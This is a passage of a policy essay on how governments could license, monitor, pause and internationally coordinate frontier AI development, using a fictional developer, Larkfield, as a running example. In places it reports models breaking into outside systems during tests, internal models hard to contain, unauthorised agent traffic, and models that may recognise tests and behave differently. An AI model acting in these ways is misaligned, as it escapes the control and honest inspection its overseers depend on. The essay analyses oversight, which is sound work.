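Licensing can also protect the companies it is meant to control from competition. Just Security argues that the leading developers may welcome becoming trusted partners because it keeps smaller rivals out, and that a mandatory version would entrench their advantage. Within a day of the June order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach agencies about becoming trusted partners, before anyone had published the qualifications. A law can reduce this danger by exempting small developers. The July FRONTIER Act limits continuing outside assessment to companies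 with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. However, those companies would choose their own assessors, who may be reluctant to fail a client they want to keep.

In May 2026, a month before the directive, Loesel proposed keeping testing voluntary. Developers have shared models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2024, and under the proposal they could give it a few weeks' notice of any new capability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues, in effect, that the choice between licensing and no licensing no longer exists, because the government already decides which frontier models Americans may use. It adds that nobody, apparently including the government, knows what a developer must do to get permission.

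This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that defeating a licensing bill would leave companies free. An unwritten licence has the faults that Loesel fears, including political leverage over what models say, and it has no criteria for a developer to challenge. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* therefore proposes mandatory vetting by either the government centre or licensed private bodies.

But a statutory system would not necessarily replace the existing bad one. Even if Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a president could still telephone a company whose model had just received its licence. To prevent this, Congress would also have to close the other routes by making the new procedure exclusive and limiting the use of export controls against products sold at home. An opponent of licensing could support those limits even if Congress never created a licence.

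## What a government must be able to see and stop

Even under a good licensing law, officials could fail to stop a dangerous model. The company might not tell them about it, they might misread the test results, or a thief might copy the weights before officials acted. How well the law works depends on the government's inspectors, records and equipment, and most of these take longer to put in place than a model takes to build.

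### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a company called Larkfield rents 20,000 AI chips from a cloud provider. It spends 35 days on pre-training and another 35 on post-training. Its engineers begin using the model for their own work halfway through post-training, and the company plans to sell it two months later. The country has an AI authority with the legal power to stop the project at any point.

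| Step | What the authority must know | Who can tell it | Who orders a stop | If Larkfield refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | How many, where, for how long and for whom | The cloud provider | A senior official, after a hearing | The provider withholds the chips |
| Pre-training | How much computing the run will use, and what Larkfield's last model could do | Larkfield, with the provider's bills as a check | A senior official | The provider disconnects the chips |
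| Post-training | Which new abilities appear in tests | Evaluators inside the company, and its staff | A senior official, or an inspector in an emergency | The provider disconnects the chips, and managers face fines |
| Internal use | What the model may do unsupervised, and who can reach the weights | Evaluators, security logs and staff | An inspector on the spot, with a hearing within days | The provider disconnects the servers, and police secure any copies |
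| Release | Test results, safeguards and known faults | Larkfield and the government's own testers | A senior official, subject to appeal | A court bars sales, and the provider stops running the service |

The cloud provider matters at every step because it can cut off a customer whose managers ignore an order. If Larkfield owned its data centre, the authority would need the police or the electricity company instead. None of the three could help once Larkfield had published the weights.

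Larkfield would lose least if officials stopped the project at the beginning, when it would give up only its place in the queue for chips. But officials can learn almost nothing from a chip order about what the model will be able to do. They learn more each week, while the project becomes more expensive to abandon and the weights become more valuable to thieves. An authority with only one checkpoint has to act either before it knows enough or late, so it needs several.

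### Reporting compute and training runs

Suppose each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. In 35 days, or about three million seconds, 20,000 chips perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Post-training takes the same amount again, so the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶.

If the law applies above 10²⁶ operations but counts only pre-training, it does not cover Larkfield's model. If it counts both stages, the project passes the threshold on day 58, several days after the engineers start using the model. The authority therefore needs to know about planned runs as well as finished ones.

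The government can check Larkfield's figures against the provider's bills. Bills for running 20,000 chips for 70 days would cover 33.6 million chip-hours. If Larkfield declares only 24 million, the missing 9.6 million would be enough to run every chip for 20 days. Larkfield could have used them on a failed experiment or an undeclared second model. The bills can't show which, but an inspector who sees the gap can ask Larkfield to explain it.

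Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a report on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter. It also recommends one whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, rises by a set amount, and whenever a model shows any ability on a list drawn up in advance. The paper is about a project run by the US government, but an authority could ask a private company for the same reports.

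The number of tests depends heavily on how large an increase in compute triggers them. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. A 16-fold increase would therefore require four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants companies to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to justify a pause, so that officials have time to respond. President Biden's 2023 reporting order lacked this kind of detail; it never told companies which tests to run.

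Dean Ball, the former White House official, doubts that the model is the right thing to regulate. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, and that many compute thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to post-training. He would instead regulate the company, including its security practices and every model it develops, whether or not customers can use it. His scheme is voluntary and protects companies from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight, but his reasons for regulating companies apply equally to a compulsory scheme.

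A rule that covers only big companies would miss a small one that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Reports from cloud providers would partly fill the gap, since providers know about their small customers too.

### Evaluators inside the company

Larkfield's reports will contain only what Larkfield chose to measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This slightly overstates the problem, because government institutes also test models, though they depend on the companies for access.

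An evaluator at Larkfield would need to read the training logs, question the engineers and test versions of the model without its safeguards. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and a thief who had the weights could retrain it to comply. American government testers already get such versions from developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that by May they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

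Evaluators also need a lot of computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's finding that tests run with too little computing power can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that fails to break into a test network with one hour of computing might succeed with ten, and a determined attacker would pay for the extra computing.

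In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the same access their employees have. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but think it falls short of bank supervision, the model Anthropic cited. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can question the bank, then warn it, then give it orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the laboratories pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ supervisors. A supervisor's concern would go to a named manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a deadline at each step.

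The supervisor could stop three things: a training run above a set amount of compute, the release of a model above a set level of ability, and the use of AI agents outside a sealed test environment. The list is short, so a company would know in advance where it might have to wait. The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

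Evaluators will still miss things that staff notice. Hastings-Woodhouse wants engineers to have a formal channel for dissent, with a representative who speaks for them so they can stay anonymous. Somebody would have to resolve each complaint, not just record it. A Larkfield engineer who found a strange entry in the logs could then raise it without risking her job.

### Protecting the weights

If a thief copied Larkfield's weights on day 60, an order on day 65 would stop Larkfield but not the thief. A trillion weights take up two terabytes, which a thief could copy in less than five hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If Larkfield limited all traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to ten million bits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving the security staff a much better chance of noticing it.

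Such a limit is easier to set for an internal model than for a popular product, whose servers have to send answers to millions of customers. It also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying a hard drive out of the building. Larkfield could deal with that by requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights and by keeping the weights encrypted when they are not in use.

Without government help, it may be impossible for companies to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. Intelligence agencies can warn a company about a planned attack, help vet its staff and test its security by trying to break into its systems.

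Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend voluntary security standards for the whole chain of companies involved in frontier AI. Voluntary standards would be a quick start, but thieves would target the companies that ignored them. A licensing authority could make the standards compulsory.

Inspection can weaken security, because every evaluator with access to the weights is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. The authority can reduce this risk by having its evaluators test the model on Larkfield's servers, with no way to download it.

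### The American and British testing institutes

No government yet has an authority like the one in the example. The United States and Britain have testing institutes of very different sizes. Britain's AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026.

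Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A government loan brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

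| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number, by Transformer's July account | More than 100 technical staff |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million, before the £120 million promised in October |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |
| Head | Acting director | Interim director |

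Neither institute can match the industry's pay. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that most staff at the British institute can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that the American centre should recruit experts for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in the House would double the centre's budget to $20 million, though the sponsor thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

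More money would not make anyone act on the results. Transformer reports that the American centre seems to have tested Fable 5 only days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it, but that the tests had little influence on the decision. Politicians, their advisers and business leaders had the most influence.

The centre has also lost much of its independence. In April the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its reports on models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes an October plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

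Supporters of the change say that working more closely with the president could bring the centre influence and money, and Fable 5 suggests that it needed the influence. Ending publication is harder to defend, because if the centre finds a model dangerous and the president approves it anyway, neither Congress nor the voters will know that he overruled his own experts.

The British institute publishes much of its research and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train those models, though the institute calls its access to development methods privileged. The institute also depends on foreign goodwill. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had seen Mythos and Fable before their release.

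The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that by September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. Britain's testing institute said that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his admission that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

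An authority able to supervise Larkfield would need both jurisdiction over developers and a strong testing institute. The United States has jurisdiction over the developers, but its testing centre is small and weakened. Britain has the stronger institute but no leading developer of its own to regulate.

### Rehearsing a stop

At three on a Sunday morning, Larkfield's evaluator sees the model trying to reach a part of the network it has no reason to use. She needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to act before the office opens.

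Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for reporting urgent intelligence, which began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would let both technical staff and senior leaders call an emergency pause, so that neither has to persuade the other first.

The authority could test the arrangements with an unannounced drill. It would order a pause, then measure how long the right person takes to answer and how long the chips take to stop. It should also check whether copies of the model are still running elsewhere, and whether the cloud provider can cut the connection without Larkfield's help.

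A drill during training is affordable. Developers regularly save their progress, so an interruption loses little work. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a six-hour pause costs Larkfield about $360,000, a small fraction of the project's total cost.

Stopping a model that people already rely on is much harder. Larkfield's engineers may use it to write code and watch for intruders, so switching it off suddenly could leave the company less secure. The authority could prepare smaller steps, such as cutting the model's internet access or requiring a person to approve each of its actions. Britain has begun to build some of this capacity. Its October budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

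### Models that never reach the public

If the authority refuses to let Larkfield sell its model, the company can still use the model to write software, design chips and help train its successor. The refusal protects customers but hardly slows development, and it may leave the most capable systems inside the company, where outsiders can see least.

This is already a practical problem. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

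Anthropic is right about this. Besides theft and escape, Hastings-Woodhouse warns that the developer's own staff could misuse a model before its release, or that it could speed up AI research so much that people could no longer follow the work. A law that controls releases is enough if the main worry is customers misusing AI, but addressing any of these other dangers requires a law that covers internal use.

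Such a law could require permission whenever a company gives a model significantly more freedom. Larkfield could let its model suggest experiments without approval, for example, but would need approval before letting the model run them on thousands of chips by itself. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve such changes and each new training run. It would be difficult to decide which changes need approval. A company may adjust its models' permissions many times a day, and a board that had to approve every adjustment would soon approve them without reading them.

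### Laws, reviews and the speed of AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on 20 November 2026 that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of METR's tasks involve software. If the trend holds, the time horizon grows in t months by a factor of

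2^(t / 3.6)

Under the SAFE AI Act, most rules would start 18 months after the bill became law. In that time, the length of tasks that AI models can handle could double five times, or grow by a factor of 32. METR found that the best public models could handle some tasks of up to 27 hours. A 32-fold increase would bring that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A 30-day review is far less of a problem, since task length would grow by only about a fifth in that time.

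The trend may not hold. If the doubling time rose to seven months, the length of tasks a model can do would grow about sixfold over 18 months. A model that can do tasks 32 times as long is also not 32 times as dangerous, because a single doubling may matter more than the next four if it lets the model complete a harmful task for the first time. The Star describes one such task, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a skilled hacker about 20 hours.

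Even with the slower trend, officials who spent those 18 months writing detailed tests for today's models would probably have to start again. Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that officials can update faster than Congress can amend a statute. They also recommend building up the government's expertise and sources of information before anyone is sure that strict rules are necessary, and argue that taxpayers, not AI companies, would bear most of the cost. Flexible definitions give officials more discretion, so a law that allowed such definitions would need a good system of appeals.

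Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish two times for every new generation of model. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope everyone agreed on beforehand. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

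Suppose Larkfield finishes a new model every 70 days and each review takes 90 days. With one review team, the reviews would be about two models behind after two years. A second team could clear the backlog, but each review would still end 20 days after the next model was ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for starting a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important problems in the last one.

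The two numbers do not measure safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. The laboratory would therefore also publish, in advance, a rule stating which checks it must complete before its next step. One laboratory could publish all this alone, but if it also stopped when a review was late, its competitors would gain, so Rosenbacke and colleagues leave binding rules to a later contract or law. A licensing authority could impose the rule on every domestic company at once, though not on foreign ones.

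Companies would have an incentive to cheat, for example by starting the building clock late or agreeing to a very narrow review, so an outside supervisor would have to keep the clocks and the original records. It is also unclear how to time a generation when a company changes its model's weights every week. The authority could set a review date each quarter, but that date could fall just before a major change.

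### When the developer cannot control its model

A government gives a stop order to Larkfield's managers, who must then make the model comply. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. A scientific panel established by the UN warned that stopping one such incident did not show that people could control more capable models.

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard this will be for systems more capable than people. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that building advanced AI safely could be anything from very easy to impossible. Controlling the company would more or less give a government control of the model if alignment is easy, but not if it is impossible, because then the company could not control the model either.

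Inspection also becomes less reliable. The British institute is studying whether models can recognise that they are being tested and then behave differently. If they can, good behaviour during an inspection is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

A government can still use its authority over people and machines. It can require Larkfield to run the model on isolated computers, limit what the model may do, or prevent the next training run. Hastings-Woodhouse wants formal checkpoints at which developers would have to present evidence that it is safe to continue. Officials would then no longer need to demonstrate a danger that nobody fully understands.

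She also wants project leaders to decide early which results would show that alignment was going badly, such as methods against deception that work on small models but fail on larger ones. The leaders must then be willing to give up the goal of building more powerful AI quickly. The most useful thing the law can do about models that developers cannot control is to stop companies from building them.

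### Whether a seized laboratory would still work

If Larkfield refused every order, the government might take over the company. It would gain the chips, the code and the weights, but could not force the researchers to stay. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years in a technical role at a frontier laboratory, argues that much of what keeps a laboratory at the frontier is tacit knowledge, or know-how that people have never written down. Engineers often cannot explain why one training run worked better than another.

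The essay imagines the government forcing Anthropic to produce a version of Claude that refuses fewer military requests. The work takes twice as long as usual because people put in less effort. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment. Investors grow nervous and the government has to rescue the company, bringing in security clearances and extra paperwork. The government ends up controlling a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

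The best real evidence in this thought experiment is indirect. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up by early 2026. That shows how hard it is to assemble a good team, but not how an existing team would react to a takeover. A government could also let the staff keep working for their old employer under a government contract, as the United States did at many of its atomic laboratories after 1947.

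The effect of staff departures depends on why the government stepped in. A small technical team could shut down Larkfield's training run or keep its existing model working for the army. The army would benefit only temporarily, since jhallard expects an unimproved model to fall behind its commercial rivals within about three months. The government would need most of the researchers to build a better model, and it would need the alignment specialists, who might be the first to leave, to build it safely. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so departing employees could take their knowledge to another laboratory the following week.

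AI may weaken the researchers' position by taking over more of their work. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but jhallard thinks one run by 15 executives and a largely automated research system would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government that waited might then gain control without driving anyone away. But the laboratory would have fewer engineers to notice a problem, warn an inspector or refuse a dangerous order, and it would rely more on AI systems that nobody may be able to control.

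## The objection that this is only managed competition

A government with good laws and capable inspectors could still use them mainly to help its own companies win. Critics therefore call national control managed competition, meaning rivalry that governments steer but do not end. Some think the state will protect the leading developers from newcomers while calling this public control. Others expect each government to organise its developers to beat those of rival countries, so that the race continues with more money and less openness.

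These complaints can conflict. Breaking up a domestic cartel adds competitors to the race, and an agreement among companies to slow down looks a lot like a cartel.

### A supervised cartel

If a licence cost a developer $50 million in tests, lawyers and security staff, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it on the licence, while one with $100 million would spend 50%. Subsidies and security clearances can also favour established companies. Officials tend to give money to companies they already know, and a newcomer cannot compete for classified work until the government has vetted it, which took 18 months in Anthropic's case.

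In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control its regulator. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but thought the company's leaders were sincere. Even if they are, the company can still profit from a rule that keeps its rivals out.

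Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for new federal laws. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam argued that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and exclude everyone else.

A rule that applies only at the frontier does not affect a small company until it gets that far. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller developers. Forcing the leaders to wait would even help the companies behind them catch up. But once a challenger reaches the threshold, the same limit stops it from overtaking the leaders. Le Pogam's worry about who writes the rules is also reasonable, since the companies know far more about frontier models than most officials do.

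In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but objects that the company currently winning the race should not set its pace. This is a good argument against self-regulation but not against national control, because if the companies cannot police themselves, somebody with public authority has to police them.

The danger of a cartel is greatest when companies and government set the pace together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He admitted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. AI users have since sued several companies for agreeing to slow down.

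Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limit itself and applying it to any developer that met published criteria. Trucking companies that obey the same speed limit are not a cartel, because they did not choose the limit and new companies can use the same roads. The comparison would fail if the government also guaranteed the leading developers' contracts or owned shares in them, since it would then have its own reasons to protect them.

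### How two cautious governments end up racing

Even a well-drafted national law cannot solve the problem between countries, because no legislature can write rules for both sides. Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself makes another state less safe, which then responds.

Suppose American officials fear that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger their country. They restrict chip exports and bring American laboratories closer to the intelligence agencies. Chinese officials see the restrictions and the new ties without knowing the intentions behind them, so they prepare for the worst by paying for domestic chips and directing Chinese laboratories more firmly. American officials take this as proof that they were right to worry. Neither government wanted a race, but both now have less time for safety tests and more reason to keep secrets.

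AI makes the dilemma worse because nobody can count it like planes or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead and might even go to war, each expecting to win. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If they are right, an American race meant to counter a Chinese effort could instead provoke one.

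The table shows why both governments might race even though both would prefer not to. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is, first for the United States and then for China.

| | China restrains its developers | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains its developers** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **The US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too, but 12 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, and China is in the same position. So both race and get 1, when they could each have had 10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

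In this situation, national control does not help. A government that could direct every developer in the country would direct them to race, and they would probably race more effectively than they could on their own.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake. For the sake of argument, they accept what supporters of a race usually assume: the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. They then ask what would happen to a country that raced on those assumptions.

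The leader's rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Spying would not remove the problem. If the rival could steal the weights, the leader would have no lead, and if the rival could not steal them, it would have more reason to attack. The leader would be safe only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win. But a rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, a project of this size would be very hard to hide, and a rival that expected to win would have to be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

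The leading country might also lose control of the AI it built. An AI that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army too. It would also have to improve extremely fast to give one country such a lead, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the winner's own democracy by giving a few people overwhelming power.

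They therefore value racing alone at 2 instead of 12. (Their table reverses the payoffs for one-sided racing, but their text makes the meaning clear.) The game is now a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

The payoffs also show how much trust each state needs. Let x be the value of racing alone, and p the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth xp + (1 − p). Restraint is better when

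p > 1 / (11 − x), provided that x is less than 10

If x is 2, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification need not be perfect. If x is 9, the government needs to be more than 50% confident, and if x is 10 or more, it has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

Whether leaders race therefore depends largely on what they believe about x. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally terrible, they will still race to build it.

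*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If governments consider the catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they worry less about it and are nearly level, both race. In between, the result may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the country behind it races to catch up. That last case should worry Americans, because a cautious leader could lose its lead.

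Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is weak evidence of how the people who would decide see the risk. It does not cover Chinese leaders, and President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

*The Manhattan Trap* is also too optimistic about inspection. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet part of the wider economy. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both conditions, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out because of its enormous data centres. In 2026, however, the companies that came closest to automating AI research were also selling models to the public. Satellite photographs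 of their data centres cannot show whether the companies are using the chips to serve customers or to design the next model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without trusting them. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, the others sabotage its project. Racing alone is then no longer worth the 12 shown in the table, because the rival would wreck the project before it succeeded.

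A worried government would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly damage the training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes and wider hostilities would be the last resorts.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that this situation already exists, because sabotage is much easier than defence. But they think governments must work to keep it stable by making clear in advance what would provoke each response and by building large data centres far from cities. Governments should not try to make the data centres invulnerable, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

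*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that sabotage under the plan would slow AI development but not stop it permanently, and could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking, missiles would be the only threat left.

A saboteur also has to know when to act. OpenAI's own engineers needed about two months to understand the unauthorised traffic from their AI agents, and a foreign spy would have to work faster with less information. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that saboteurs can hide more easily because training runs are unpredictable. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not be deterred, and one that makes the opposite mistake may retaliate against an innocent country. Wrecking one data centre also does not destroy a model once its developer has copied the weights to several places.

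If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, governments need more control over their own companies. A country could be attacked because of a training run that a private company started and that its government had no legal power to stop.

### How each side reads the other's controls

Beijing has many ways to influence its AI companies without owning them. According to the Cairo Review, the government builds large computing platforms and leases capacity on them, buys AI services, sets technical standards and draws private companies into joint projects with state-owned ones. A 2025 law reaffirms that private companies are an important part of the economy.

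Officials have reason to stop short of a takeover. The best Chinese laboratories depend on talented engineers, paying customers and some freedom to experiment, and a takeover could drive the engineers away. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if an indispensable company defied it, if a model caused a serious incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private companies could also lead Beijing to the takeover that many Americans fear.

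China and the United States each tend to see the other's controls as preparation for conflict. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values override national security. American analysts often treat Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that these laboratories are deeply involved with the Chinese military, although American officials have said that DeepSeek is.

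Safety proposals face the same suspicion. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China dismissed Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. These criticisms were unfair to the part of the essay that proposed cooperation with China. But Amodei also wanted to keep American export controls, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask why a shared safety effort should leave one side permanently short of chips.

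The two governments have still taken some small steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the White House's new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Albergotti's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, China is also setting up a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The Cairo Review regards narrow agreements like these as the best realistic outcome of talks, while the main race continues, and warns that the two sides may only repeat their first principles. Even the best outcome would be managed competition between states, which could prevent a war that began with a misunderstanding but would not give anyone more time to make AI safe.

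### What one company can do alone

In a July 2026 open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

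Amodei had already promised to let in outside evaluators. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

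He called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay probably slowed the field by much less, because only one stage of one company's work started late while its competitors carried on. On 18 November, for example, Google released its fourth frontier model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

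Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to resume. The writer still believes that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already reported a delay in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

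Evaluators inside a company can help only as far as the company lets them. Four researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from their report, saying that it could help competitors. A public authority with a legal duty of secrecy could demand such evidence from every developer without passing it to their rivals.

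Amodei hopes that a leading company can encourage its competitors to adopt better safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. The same objection applies to a government that wants to win the AI race so it can set the rules.

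A national law could achieve more than a single company can. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. No American company would then lose ground to another for being careful. But Chinese companies would not have to wait, and Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, two 90-day waits would use up about six months of that lead. A country can be cautious on its own for a while, but it needs an agreement with its rivals to stay cautious for long.

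### A promise that a government can keep

The payoff table assumes that each government can choose whether its country races. The American government mostly cannot, because no statute clearly lets the president stop an American company from training a model at home. If Trump and Xi Jinping agreed tomorrow to limit training, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that Trump could make OpenAI comply. Xi could probably make Chinese companies comply, but American officials would find it hard to check whether he had, because China has no free press or independent courts.

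The best reply to the objection about states is that a government can promise restraint only if it can bind its own developers, so national control is a condition of any treaty, whatever else it may be used for. In Belfield's (2024) plan, each country first requires its developers to report large training runs, assess their risks and accept audits. An international agency then brings the national systems into line and monitors them. Finally, countries that do not meet the agency's standards lose the right to import the most advanced chips.

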